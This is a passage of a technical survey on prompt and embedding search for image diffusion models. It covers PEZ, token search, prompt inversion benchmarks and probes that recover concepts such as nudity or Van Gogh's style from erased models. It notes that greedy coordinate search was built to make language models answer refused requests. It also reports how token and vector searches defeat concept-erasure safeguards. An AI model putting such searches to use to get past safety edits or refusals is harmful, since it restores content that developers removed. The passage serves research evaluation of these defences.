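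The poor transfer could also be due to the map. It fits the directions in which ordinary tokens differ, but a learned deviation may point in a direction in which they hardly vary. In that case, a more flexible map might transfer it better. Trabucco and colleagues cite earlier work in which some prompt vectors did transfer between language models with the same architecture and task but different weights.

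### A new word or an adversarial perturbation?

Gal and colleagues call a learned vector a pseudo-word. Trabucco and colleagues compare it to an adversarial perturbation, a small change to an input, found by an optimiser, that drastically alters a model's output. Evidence supports both descriptions.

A learned vector can act as a noun in a sentence. Gal and colleagues trained a vector on photographs of a bowl, and in new pictures the bowl held food. A learned toy kept its bird-like head while its colours changed to suit an album cover. The vectors were not trained to produce either result, so the rest of the model must have treated them much like the vectors of ordinary words. The model did poorly at placing two learned objects side by side, but this is only weak evidence that learned vectors don't work like words, because image models often handle spatial relations poorly with ordinary words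 too.

The comparison with adversarial perturbations fits the vectors confined to a ball. They stay close to an unrelated word but override its meaning, while random moves in the same neighbourhood do not change it. Their effect also depends heavily on the model, whereas ordinary words work in all three models. But an adversarial perturbation normally causes a mistake, such as a classifier taking a cat for a vase, while these vectors made the model draw the vase the user wanted.

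How well a vector combines with other words seems to be a matter of degree. Kim and colleagues found that a vector of normal length that points roughly towards the word for its class follows prompts better but reproduces the object less faithfully. Gal and colleagues could shift this balance by changing the learning rate. A vector can also work as a word in one model and fail in another, since it was trained with only one.

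The evidence doesn't show whether vectors that started from unrelated words combine with new text. Gal and colleagues tested this only for vectors that started from related words, and Trabucco and colleagues, who started from unrelated words, scored only whether the concept appeared. A direct test would be to train two sombrero vectors, one confined near "hat" and one near "strawberry", and use both in prompts about beaches, oil paintings and people. If the images from both matched the prompts equally well, a word's position in the embedding table would matter much less than the word reading suggests. If the vector near "strawberry" worked only in sentences like those used in training, the adversarial reading would fit better.

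## Experiments that search for real tokens

Anyone can type a prompt made of real tokens into any image model, which isn't possible with a learned vector. Researchers have developed token search for images largely on prompt inversion, the harmless task of finding a prompt that makes an image model produce something similar to a given picture. A prompt alone can't be expected to reproduce the picture exactly, because the output also depends on the starting noise. *Dual Inversion for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) therefore recovers both a prompt and an estimate of the noise.

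Generating pictures to score every candidate prompt would be very slow. Williams and colleagues calculate that one common search method would need at least 512 pictures per step, or 1.5 million for a single prompt over 3,000 steps. Most methods instead maximise the cosine similarity between the prompt's pooled embedding and CLIP's vector for the target picture. This similarity is a proxy objective, a score that is quick to compute and is used in place of checking what the image model would generate.

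### PEZ

In *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, Yuxin Wen and colleagues present PEZ, which keeps a free vector $p$ at each position of the prompt but computes gradients only at real tokens. Each step finds the token vector nearest to $p$, computes the gradient of the loss there, and applies it to the unprojected vector:

$$p\;\leftarrow\;p-\gamma\,\nabla L(\mathrm{Proj}(p)),$$

where $\gamma$ is the step size. Older methods replaced $p$ itself with the nearest token vector after every step, which erases small moves. In the three-token example from the section on the mathematics, a step size of 0.001 moves the vector from A by 0.06, and projection then puts it straight back on A, every time. PEZ adds the moves up, and after eight of them the vector is nearer to C. In the experiments, PEZ worked with learning rates from 0.001 to 100, while two methods that project after every step did little better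 than random prompts at low rates.

Adding up the moves doesn't guarantee a good token, though. Starting from (0.3, 0) with a step size of 0.01, PEZ does this:

| Step | Unprojected vector | Nearest token | Gradient at that token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.3, 0) | A | (60, 0) |
| 2 | (−0.3, 0) | C | (−120, 0) |
| 3 | (0.9, 0) | A | (60, 0) |
| 4 | (0.3, 0) | A | (60, 0) |

By step 4 the vector is back where it started, so the cycle repeats. PEZ visits A, with a loss of 9, and C, with a loss of 36, but never B, with a loss of 1. Another step size wouldn't help, because the gradients at A and C both point along the $x$ axis, and B is not the nearest token to any point on that axis.

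Even if PEZ starts at B, it doesn't stay there. The gradient at B is (0, 2), so the vector drifts towards the origin, and after 28 steps it is nearer to A. It then alternates between A and C and never returns to B. It makes sense to keep the best prompt PEZ has visited, as Williams and colleagues did, instead of the last one, and to start from several random prompts.

Wen and colleagues tested PEZ on 100 pictures from each of four collections: LAION, MS-COCO, Celeb-A (portraits of celebrities) and Lexica. They optimised eight tokens for 3,000 steps, gave the prompts to Stable Diffusion 2, and compared the new pictures with the originals using a larger CLIP model that was not used in the search. The main baseline was CLIP Interrogator, a popular tool that captions the picture and then adds phrases with a high CLIP similarity to it from a bank of about 100,000.

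| Method | Tokens | LAION | MS-COCO | Celeb-A | Lexica |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 8 | 0.697 | 0.677 | 0.602 | 0.711 |
| PEZ, best of five starts | 8 | 0.705 | 0.692 | 0.614 | 0.722 |
| AutoPrompt, projecting after every step | 8 | 0.689 | 0.669 | 0.595 | 0.702 |
| CLIP Interrogator | about 77 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.558 | 0.762 |
| CLIP Interrogator, shortened | 8 | 0.539 | 0.575 | 0.360 | 0.532 |
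| Free vectors | 8 | 0.408 | 0.420 | 0.451 | 0.554 |

PEZ scored only about 0.01 higher than the older gradient method. Its prompts were far better than CLIP Interrogator's at equal length, but CLIP Interrogator's captions were cut off after eight tokens, which makes them a weak baseline.

The free vectors did worst at full length. This doesn't contradict the relaxation bound, which applies only to the score that the search optimises. That score depends only on the pooled embedding, and free token vectors can make that embedding match a picture while the rows passed to the U-Net are unlike anything it was trained on. Real tokens limit how far those rows can differ from the training data. Free vectors work well in textual inversion, which optimises the U-Net's own loss, so the poor result here probably comes from combining them with a proxy objective.

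Prompt length had a similar effect. Longer prompts always lowered the loss, but the resemblance of the pictures peaked at about 16 tokens.

### Unreadable prompts that work

Most of the prompts PEZ finds mix real words with fragments. One of them, "translucent abyss assaulted surfing featured regrann nbappinterest", makes Stable Diffusion draw a surfer inside a wave. Wen and colleagues found that the prompt doesn't need "assaulted" or "nbappinterest" but does need "regrann", which isn't a dictionary word. Without it, a second person could appear or the surfboard could break apart.

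A search that optimises only CLIP similarity does not favour readable text. CLIP was trained on internet captions, which contain hashtags, usernames and words run together, so an odd token can have a strong and quite specific association. Williams and colleagues tested several methods on a picture of a smiling goblin covered in branches, and one search returned the token "criticalrole", the name of a web series about a game of Dungeons & Dragons. A person describing the picture would be unlikely to write that, but CLIP associates the token with a whole genre of creatures.

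These prompts behave like text in other ways. The prompts Wen and colleagues found with an open CLIP model also worked in Midjourney, a commercial image generator. Joining a prompt for painted horses on a beach to one for a forest at sunset produced a picture that combined the two. The method can also shorten a long prompt by matching its pooled embedding instead of a picture's. Three or four tokens sometimes kept the general idea of a prompt with more than thirty.

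### Other ways to choose the tokens

Andy Zou and colleagues published greedy coordinate gradient search in 2023 as a way to make language models answer requests they were trained to refuse. It uses the token-swap estimate to shortlist replacements for every position. It then draws a random batch of single swaps from the shortlists, computes the true loss for each, and makes the swap with the lowest loss. The random search that Williams and colleagues tested does the same without the gradient, drawing replacements from the whole vocabulary.

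AutoDAN, another method for language models, builds a prompt from left to right. When it chooses the next token, it can add each candidate's log-probability under a language model to that candidate's score, which favours readable text.

A further option is to optimise probabilities over tokens. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On Discrete Prompt Optimization for Diffusion Models*, give the text encoder a weighted average of token vectors,

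$$\tilde e=\sum_i w_i\,e_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\exp\bigl((\log\alpha_i+g_i)/\eta\bigr)}{\sum_j\exp\bigl((\log\alpha_j+g_j)/\eta\bigr)}.$$

The numbers $\alpha_i$ are the learned probabilities, and $g_i$ is fresh random noise from the Gumbel distribution. As the temperature $\eta$ approaches zero, the weight in each draw concentrates on one token, which is token $i$ with probability $\alpha_i$. If $\alpha$ is 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog", about seven draws in ten give "cat". The weights are smooth functions of $\alpha$, so gradient descent can adjust $\alpha$.

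Wang and colleagues set $\eta=1$, so the encoder mostly receives blends of tokens. A blend can have a low loss even when every token in it is bad, as with the mixture of A and C. They therefore use the learned probabilities only to choose starting prompts for an evolutionary search, which recombines and alters real prompts and keeps the ones that score best.

PRISM, by Yutong He and colleagues, searches for prompts without using gradients. A language model that can also process images writes a prompt for the target picture, and an image model generates a picture from it. The language model then compares the result with the target and revises the prompt. In the comparison below, PRISM ran six of these searches in parallel for five rounds each, so it tried about 30 prompts for each picture, while greedy coordinate search tried 1.5 million.

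### The 2024 comparison of seven methods

Williams and colleagues took 100 prompts that people had written for Stable Diffusion, generated ten pictures from each with version 2.1, and used seven methods to recover a prompt from every picture. They then generated two new pictures from each recovered prompt. The methods were PEZ, greedy coordinate search, random search, AutoDAN with and without a language model, PRISM, and BLIP-2, an image captioner that doesn't search. PRISM used GPT-4o mini, so these results reflect models from 2024.

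| Prompts | FID | KID | Similarity of text to the original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 209.8 | −0.001 | – |
| PRISM | 262.0 | 0.0385 | 0.440 |
| BLIP-2 | 270.1 | 0.0489 | 0.397 |
| PEZ | 280.4 | 0.0482 | 0.346 |

FID is unreliable with so few pictures per prompt, which is why even the original prompts scored 209.8. KID doesn't have this bias, and it was close to zero for the original prompts, as it should be. PEZ and BLIP-2 are practically tied, since KID slightly favours one and FID the other. AutoDAN with a language model produced pictures about as close as the captioner's. Without one, it did about as poorly as greedy coordinate search and random search. (The text comparison penalises gibberish whatever picture it produces, so it says less about the searches.)

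CLIP similarity gave nearly the opposite ranking. Greedy coordinate search and AutoDAN with a language model had the highest scores, and PEZ scored slightly lower. Even the weakest optimiser scored higher than PRISM, BLIP-2 and the original prompts.

The searches found prompts with a higher CLIP similarity than the original prompts, but these prompts produced pictures less like the targets. This is the strongest evidence against the proxy objective, because a search that had failed to optimise would have found prompts with a lower similarity than the originals. Even a perfect search on this score would have chosen a higher-scoring prompt over the original, so more computing time would not reliably fix the problem.

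PRISM's lead is harder to interpret because PRISM has a different objective from the optimisers, uses actual pictures, and gets its prompts from a model trained on human writing. The two versions of AutoDAN are easier to compare because they differ only in whether they use a language model. Adding the language model improved the pictures, which suggests that CLIP similarity works better when combined with a preference for ordinary text. But it also raised CLIP similarity, so the language model must have helped the search too.

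### Why the gradient helped so little

Williams and colleagues point out two results they can't explain. The first is that greedy coordinate search did hardly better than random search, even though it uses the gradient. Both methods came close to their best prompts within about 25 steps and then improved very slowly.

The number of possible swaps partly explains this similarity. A prompt with 16 free tokens has $16\times 49{,}408\approx 790{,}000$ possible single swaps, and random search tries about 1.5 million over 3,000 steps. If it stays near one prompt for most of the run, it will try most of that prompt's swaps without guidance. Both methods can then get stuck at a prompt that no single swap improves. This doesn't explain why the methods were so similar in the first 25 steps, when random search had tried fewer than 13,000 swaps. The token-swap estimate may be poor for CLIP because real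 tokens are far apart.

Wang and colleagues found gradients useful. They compared search methods on 30 prompts, and gradient-based search did better than evolutionary search when both could score only a few prompts. It stopped improving sooner, however, and combining the two worked best. Each evaluation required generating a complete image, so the budget was tens of evaluations instead of hundreds per step. A rough hint about which word to try is more useful when each trial takes a lot of computation. The search also had only a few substitutes to consider for each word.

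A second puzzle is that PEZ gave better pictures here than greedy coordinate search, even though Zou and colleagues had found that greedy coordinate search can make language models answer forbidden requests and PEZ fails to. Williams and colleagues suggest that the results may conflict because the models or the shapes of their loss functions differ.

Some of the contrast disappears when the methods are compared only by loss. Greedy coordinate search reached a higher CLIP similarity than PEZ, so it was the better optimiser on both tasks. With a language model, a lower loss means that the forbidden answer has become more likely, so better optimisation directly improves the result, which it may not do when the loss is a poor proxy for the goal. Williams and colleagues also noticed that PEZ stays more on topic. For the goblin picture it found "orc", "loki", "goofy" and "smiling", while greedy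 coordinate search relied on fewer relevant tokens. They suggest that the weight decay in PEZ's optimiser, which pulls the vectors towards zero, may make it less likely to settle on one powerful token.

PEZ can work on language models. Wen and colleagues used it to find prompts for classifying film reviews with GPT-2 Large. Its prompts reached 88.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 87.6 for AutoPrompt and 80.8 with no added prompt. Free vectors reached 93.4 per cent. PEZ and the vector search both optimised the task itself, unlike in the image experiments. The vectors worked only in GPT-2 Large, but PEZ's prompts also raised the accuracy of a model almost nine times larger, from 58.7 to 71.7 per cent.

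### Searching through the diffusion model

*Prompting Hard or Hardly Prompting* (Mahajan, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) searches for real tokens using the noise-prediction loss from textual inversion instead of CLIP similarity. It looks for the prompt that best helps the U-Net predict the noise added to the target picture. Each step needs only one noisy copy of the target and one forward and one backward pass through the U-Net, so the search doesn't have to generate any pictures.

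The prompt makes a difference to this loss mainly when the noise is strong. In one test, the target was a picture that Stable Diffusion had drawn of a snowy cabin in the style of Disney. Up to about time step 400, the loss was nearly the same with the correct prompt as with "Two dogs playing". The gap opened only at higher, noisier time steps. At low noise the latent itself still shows the cabin, so the text adds little. (This agrees with the finding of Yi and colleagues that the text acts mostly early in denoising, when the noise is strong.)

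Mahajan and colleagues therefore sample only time steps 500 and above. They use the same delayed projection as PEZ, but replace the usual optimiser with L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature of the loss from recent gradients. They tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 500 pictures from MS-COCO and from SUN, a collection of photographed scenes. The table gives the CLIP similarity between the target and generated pictures for MS-COCO.

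| Search | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|
| PEZ, on CLIP similarity | 0.72 |
| Full method of Mahajan and colleagues | 0.77 |
| The same, with all time steps | 0.72 |
| The same, with the Adam optimiser | 0.65 |

On SUN, the full method scored 0.77 and PEZ 0.70, even though PEZ had optimised a CLIP score and the new method had not. Replacing the proxy wasn't enough on its own. With Adam, a standard optimiser, the search did worse than PEZ, and with all time steps it only matched PEZ. The better objective is harder to optimise because it is noisier and its gradient passes back through two deep networks. The recovered prompts were also closer to human captions, though far from fluent. One for a painting of a cabin reads "in lapland stomp a cabin beautiful".

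If the goal is a property of the finished picture, the gradient has to pass back through every denoising step. According to Wang and colleagues, this takes about 750 GB of memory for Stable Diffusion 1 with 50 steps. They avoid most of the cost with a shortcut. They run the first part of the generation without storing anything for the gradient, store one denoising step, and then estimate the finished latent directly from the noise prediction $\hat\epsilon$:

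$$\hat z_0=\frac{z_t-\sigma_t\,\hat\epsilon}{\alpha_t}.$$

This is the formula for the noisy latent, solved for the clean latent. The gradient now passes through a single denoising step, which should need roughly a fiftieth of the memory, or 15 GB. The estimate is blurry when the noise is strong, so the gradient is approximate.

The experiment aimed to improve prompts that Stable Diffusion 1.4 follows badly, not to recover them. A language model proposed at most five substitutes for each word, so a ten-word prompt had up to $6^{10}$, or about 60 million, versions. Synonyms were useless, and searching for a negative prompt made of antonyms worked better. A negative prompt replaces the empty prompt in guidance, so the model moves away from it. On prompts from MS-COCO, the antonym search lowered a CLIP-based loss between the picture and the user's prompt from 0.87 to 0.82. Human judges rated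 the result as good as or better than that of Promptist, a language model trained to rewrite prompts, in 79 per cent of cases.

The same search can also look for synonyms that make the model ignore the prompt. Judges counted 44 per cent of these attempts as successful. The resulting prompts are readable and keep roughly their original meaning, so misleading the model doesn't require unreadable tokens.

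### Prompt inversion in 2025 and 2026

More recent methods increasingly use models that can describe pictures. *EDITOR* (2025) starts from an automatic caption, optimises the text embedding computed from it, and turns the result back into text. Starting from a caption should keep the vectors closer to real sentences.

*PromptEvolver* (Buchnick, Shamsian and colleagues, 2026) uses neither gradients nor vectors. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, writes ten prompts for the target picture. In each of five rounds, it merges pairs of prompts with the target as input, and sometimes corrects details. An image model draws three pictures from every new prompt, and the method keeps the ten prompts whose pictures are most similar to the target. This takes 60 prompts, 180 pictures and a little over six minutes per target.

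They also tested a much simpler baseline, in which the vision-language model writes all 60 prompts at once and the program keeps the best. The scores are CLIP similarities between target and generated pictures, computed on 100 pictures from each collection.

| Method | Lexica | MS-COCO | Celeb-A | Flickr8K | LAION |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| STEPS, a token search from 2025 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
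| CLIP Interrogator | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Vision-language model, 60 prompts at once | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| PromptEvolver, selecting by CLIP | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

On DreamSim, a measure built to agree with human judgements of similarity, the simple baseline beats all earlier methods on all five collections. On MS-COCO, for example, it scores 0.76 and the best earlier method scores 0.68. On CLIP similarity, however, CLIP Interrogator beats the baseline on three of the five collections, so Buchnick and colleagues overstate the result when they write that the baseline equals or beats all earlier methods.

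However, the baseline and PromptEvolver used FLUX.2, a recent image model, while the older methods they were compared with used other image models. Some of the difference in results may come from how well FLUX.2 follows a prompt. Since the older methods also return text, running all the prompts through one image model would show how much of the difference is due to the image model.

PromptEvolver and the baseline used the same image model and tried the same number of prompts, so that comparison is fairer, but the results still depended on the choice of score. On MS-COCO, selecting by CLIP similarity raised that score from 0.79 to 0.83, but BLIP similarity rose only from 0.85 to 0.86, and DreamSim fell from 0.76 to 0.75. Selecting by BLIP left CLIP similarity at 0.79. Much of each gain was therefore specific to the score that selected the prompts, even though these searches scored real pictures.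 When 94 people compared the two methods' pictures, they chose PromptEvolver's in 521 of 956 cases (54 per cent), a real but small improvement.

A good vision-language model is now a better starting point than gradient-based token search for recovering a usable prompt from a picture, and token search no longer leads on any of these scores. Token search is still useful for finding out what a model does with text that nobody would write, such as "regrann", which a vision-language model that writes fluent descriptions is unlikely to produce.

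### Swapping one object for another

Shahgir and colleagues used token search to study which associations Stable Diffusion 2.1 already has. They took pairs of prompts that differ in one noun, such as "A swan swimming in a lake" and "A horse swimming in a lake". The search added five tokens to the first prompt to make Stable Diffusion draw what the second describes. They ran it ten times per pair and counted a run as a success if a vision-language model judged that at least three of five pictures matched the second prompt. The vision-language model agreed with human judges in 86 per cent of cases.

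They adapted greedy coordinate search in two ways. The version that swapped several tokens per step succeeded in 26.4 per cent of 1,000 runs, and the version that swapped one token per step succeeded in 24.4 per cent, a gap small enough to be chance. The direction of the swap made a much larger difference.

| Swap | Success | Reverse swap | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse to swan, in a lake | 90% | Swan to horse | 0% |
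| Fish to turtle, in an aquarium | 90% | Turtle to fish | 0% |
| Plane to hot air balloon, at sunset | 80% | Balloon to plane | 0% |
| Human to robot, dancing in the rain | 60% | Robot to human | 0% |
| Man to woman, reading in a library | 70% | Woman to man | 50% |

To predict the direction, Shahgir and colleagues replaced the noun with a padding token, as in "A ___ swimming in a lake", and computed the encoder output. They then measured how far this blank version lies from the outputs for the two full prompts:

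$$\Delta=d(\text{target},\text{blank})-d(\text{original},\text{blank}).$$

A negative $\Delta$ means that the target is closer to what the rest of the sentence suggests on its own. The printed formula uses the symbol for cosine similarity, but $d$ must be a distance for the measure's name and the reported signs to make sense. On average, swaps with a negative $\Delta$ succeeded 40 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for those with a positive $\Delta$.

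Success also depended on how reliably the model draws the target from a plain prompt. The swap worked 60 per cent of the time when the model drew the target in at least 90 per cent of pictures and $\Delta$ was negative, but 5 per cent of the time when the target was less reliable and $\Delta$ was positive. On a larger set of 1,000 automatically generated pairs, the rates were 35 and 9 per cent, though some of those pairs were flawed, for example because both prompts described zebras. Reliability matters because the search is meant to reproduce the encoder output for the target prompt. If that output rarely produces the target, even a perfect match will rarely produce it.

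The words around a noun thus already make certain objects more likely to appear, and a suffix works best when it favours the same object. Differences in how natural the sentences are don't fully explain these preferences. People would probably expect a fish in an aquarium, for example, but Stable Diffusion is more likely to generate a turtle. The difference in perplexity, a measure of how unlikely each sentence is according to a language model, had almost no correlation with success ($r=0.05$).

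Many of the suffixes contain the target word, which partly explains why they work. The one that turned the dancing human into a robot includes "robot", and the one for the balloon includes "balloon". When Shahgir and colleagues banned the target word, the search found synonyms or spelled the word with other tokens. Many of these swaps therefore test which of two nouns in a prompt determines the image, and the asymmetry shows which one does in a given scene. A simple control would add only the target word and count how often that is enough to change the image.

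A vector search over the same five positions would help explain why the swaps failed. Success would suggest that the limit lies in the available tokens and the search for them, while failure would mean that probably no suffix of that length can override "swan".

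## Tests on models from which a concept was removed

Concept erasure, also called unlearning, changes a trained image model so that it no longer produces a chosen object, artistic style or kind of content. Developers use it to remove something unwanted, such as nudity or a particular artist's style, because training a new model on cleaned data would take far more computation. Vector search and token search can both test the edited model by looking for an input that makes it draw the concept again.

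### What erasure changes

The edit can go into the text encoder, into the U-Net's cross-attention weights, or into the rest of the U-Net. ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), an early method that most later papers use for comparison, retrains the U-Net. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, write the noise prediction that it teaches the model as

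$$\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing)-\eta\,\bigl(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing)\bigr).$$

Here $\theta^*$ stands for the original weights, $c$ for the encoder output for the concept's name, and $\eta$ for the strength of the erasure. In the earlier guidance example, the original model predicted 0.20 with the empty prompt and 0.24 with the name. With $\eta=1$, the edited model learns to predict 0.16 for the name. If its prediction for the empty prompt stays the same, guidance at a scale of 7.5 pushes the picture away from the concept, because the guided prediction is $0.20+7.5\times(0.16-0.20)=-0.10$, compared with 0.50 in the original model.

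Other methods change different weights or have a different aim:

| Method | Part it changes | What the change does |
|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | cross-attention only | reverses the effect of the concept's name |
| ESD-u | U-Net, not limited to cross-attention | the same |
| UCE | cross-attention, in a single calculation | makes the name act like some other text |
| RECE | cross-attention, repeatedly | also removes vectors that still produce the concept |
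| Gradient ascent | U-Net | makes pictures of the concept less likely |
| Task vector | U-Net | trains on the concept, then moves the weights the opposite way |
| STEREO | U-Net | finds inputs that restore the concept and trains against them |
| AdvUnlearn | text encoder | trains against prompts that restore the concept |

Some methods leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model generates a picture. Anyone who has the weights can usually switch off such an intervention, which is one reason most research edits the weights.

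### What the concept's name can test

The obvious test, typing the concept's name and looking at the picture, uses the exact input that ESD trains the model on. The edit changes the response to other encoder outputs only as far as the training generalises, and the previous sections showed that unrelated words and odd tokens can have the same effect as a name.

A picture without the concept is also weak evidence that the model can't draw it. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) points out that a diffusion model produces a coherent picture even from a random string of letters. So an edited model that draws a landscape when prompted with "dog" may have lost the ability to draw dogs, or it may just no longer connect the word with them. *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models* (2024) gives some evidence for the second possibility.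 Naming the concept in the prompt activated certain neurons in the original model but not in the edited one, where other prompts activated them again.

Most papers on erasure test only text prompts, according to *M-ErasureBench* (2025), a benchmark that also tests learned vectors and latents computed from images. Results vary even when the prompt uses the concept's plain name. In *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues report that after erasure with UCE, a classifier recognised alpine sea holly in none of the pictures but camellia in 32 per cent. After erasure with another method, camellia remained in 92 per cent.

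### Four kinds of probe

Lu and colleagues used seven erasure methods to remove ten objects, such as a church and a golf ball, and three artistic styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then tried to bring each concept back in different ways.

The first kind of probe searches for an input. Lu and colleagues used textual inversion to search for a vector, and used UnlearnDiffAtk, a published token search, to search for a prompt. The second kind gives the edited model visual context by having it either fill in a masked part of a picture of the concept or finish a picture that the original model has begun. The third adds extra random noise after every denoising step so that the process explores more widely. The fourth tracks what the model draws in place of the concept as the edit becomes stronger.

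The table shows the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column gives the accuracy on concepts that the edit should have left alone.

| Method | Name | Vector search | Token search | Finishing after 5 steps | Finishing after 10 steps | Extra noise | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |
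| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |

All seven removal methods look successful when the prompt is the concept's plain name, but under vector search their results range from 0.6 per cent for gradient ascent to 71.2 per cent for UCE. The choice of search also changes the ranking. RECE is third best against token search, at 7.2 per cent, but fifth against vector search, at 58.2 per cent.

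No single probe found everything that remained of the removed concepts. In some models edited with gradient ascent or STEREO, both searches failed to recover a church, but adding extra noise brought one back with the same prompt and seed.

The visual probes are harder to interpret. In the finishing test, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps with the concept in the prompt, and the modified model runs the rest. Yi and colleagues found that the text has most of its effect in those early steps, so if the concept is a church, the partly denoised latent may already contain its shape. A model that had lost the concept might still sharpen that shape into a church. Finishing an image after ten steps is therefore weaker evidence that a model retains the concept than generating one from pure noise.

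The mask in the filling-in test covers only about 19 per cent of the picture, but the classifier sees the whole picture. Its accuracy, which was 77.7 per cent with the unedited model and between 61.7 and 69.1 per cent with the edited ones, therefore mostly reflects the part that no model had to draw. Lu and colleagues also measured CLIP similarity inside the mask, where a lower score means that the model restored less of the concept. They name STEREO and gradient ascent as the methods that restored almost nothing, but ESD-u scored lower than gradient ascent (23.9 against 24.8).

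### Avoiding a concept and losing it

Lu and colleagues propose two explanations for how erasure works. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit redirects the model's response to the text, but the model can still draw the concept. In destruction-based removal, the text still steers the model towards the concept, but the model now assigns a low probability to such pictures and draws something similar.

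The two explanations predict different replacement pictures. If a model still steers towards a church but can't draw one, it should keep settling on the same neighbouring object, whereas if it steers away, it could end up almost anywhere. The fourth probe roughly confirmed this. Gradient ascent and the task vector method often converged on one replacement, while ESD's replacements varied. Those two methods, along with STEREO, also resisted the input searches best.

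The distinction is useful, but "removal" may partly be general damage to the model. The methods that resisted vector search, gradient ascent and STEREO, also did worst on other concepts, scoring 52 to 53 per cent compared with 75 for UCE. A model that draws everything less recognisably will also draw fewer recognisable churches, whatever input a search finds. Showing that a method destroys one concept in particular would require a model that resists the searches and still draws other things as well as before.

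Some methods fit neither description. STEREO resisted both searches, but its erased concepts came back in 21.2 per cent of pictures when the STEREO model took over after ten steps. The task vector method resisted textual inversion but still filled in recognisable parts of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*.

### Tokens and vectors on the same erased models

Lu and colleagues used an existing token search, but a better search can change the conclusion about whether a concept was removed from the same model. Beerens, Richardson and colleagues showed this with a search named RECORD in *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025). They tested copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that had been edited to remove Van Gogh's style, nudity or one of three objects. For each model and concept, they produced 50 prompts and generated ten images from each.

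With the plain name, the ESD model drew a Van Gogh in 3.4 per cent of pictures. Two earlier token searches raised this to 5.4 and 6.6 per cent, which would have suggested that the erasure was fairly robust. RECORD raised it to 64.0 per cent. For AdvUnlearn the rate went from 0.8 to 33.0 per cent, and neither earlier search had got above 2.8. (These figures come from the first version of the paper, which Beerens and colleagues have since revised.)

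Separate experiments on the same models optimised the encoder output. The table compares the results of a vector search and a token search that used the same loss. This loss measures how far the edited model's noise prediction is from the original model's prediction for the concept.

| Edited model and concept | Name | Token search | Vector search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, Van Gogh | 3.4 | 64.0 | 99.8 |
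| UCE, Van Gogh | 52.8 | 97.6 | 98.4 |
| AdvUnlearn, Van Gogh | 0.8 | 33.0 | 92.0 |
| SalUn, nudity | 1.8 | 9.0 | 99.8 |
| ScissorHands, nudity | 2.0 | 21.2 | 87.6 |
| ScissorHands, church | 1.0 | 8.6 | 64.6 |
| ScissorHands, garbage truck | 9.2 | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| SPM, parachute | 29.8 | 60.4 | 46.6 |

(SalUn, ScissorHands and SPM are further methods that edit the U-Net.)

The gap is widest for SalUn and nudity. An optimised encoder output restored the concept almost every time, but the best token search in the paper succeeded in fewer than one picture in ten. We don't know whether a better token search would close that gap, as RECORD did for ESD, because finding a vector that restores the concept doesn't imply that a prompt can restore it too.

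In the last row, the token search succeeded more often than the vector search. This does not contradict the relaxation bound, which applies to the lowest possible loss, not to success rates.

On the ScissorHands model, both searches produced fewer garbage trucks than the plain name did. This contradicts the conclusion of Beerens and colleagues that these models "can always be recalled", meaning that some prompt always restores the concept. They attribute the result to ScissorHands degrading image quality more than the other methods, which fits the pattern in the results of Lu and colleagues. They also claim, correctly, that RECORD reaches at least 33 per cent on every concept erased by AdvUnlearn. For nudity, however, RECORD's 39.2 per cent was only slightly above the 38.4 per cent that the plain name gave.

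### Results from 2026

Kim and colleagues ran all three tests on a larger set of erasure methods. Their token search was UnlearnDiffAtk, and their vector search was CCE, a form of textual inversion. They also ran the tests on the unedited model, which shows how high a score can reasonably get. Each cell gives the percentage of pictures with the concept for the name, the token search and the vector search, in that order. (A tench is a freshwater fish.)

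| Model | Nudity | Van Gogh | Tench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 35 / 40 / 57 | 74 / 84 / 64 | 97 / 92 / 98 |
| ESD | 3 / 4 / 53 | 0 / 18 / 13 | 4 / 40 / 95 |
| AdvUnlearn | 24 / 1 / 65 | 1 / 4 / 57 | 0 / 2 / 95 |
| AGE | 0 / 2 / 27 | 0 / 14 / 12 | 64 / 96 / 99 |
| STEREO | 0 / 0 / 20 | 0 / 6 / 4 | 0 / 0 / 4 |
| ReCARE | 0 / 0 / 11 | 0 / 6 / 6 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

On nudity, the search succeeded 53 per cent of the time against ESD and 57 per cent of the time against the unedited model, so ESD gave almost no protection against it. The search's success rate was higher against AdvUnlearn than against the unedited model.

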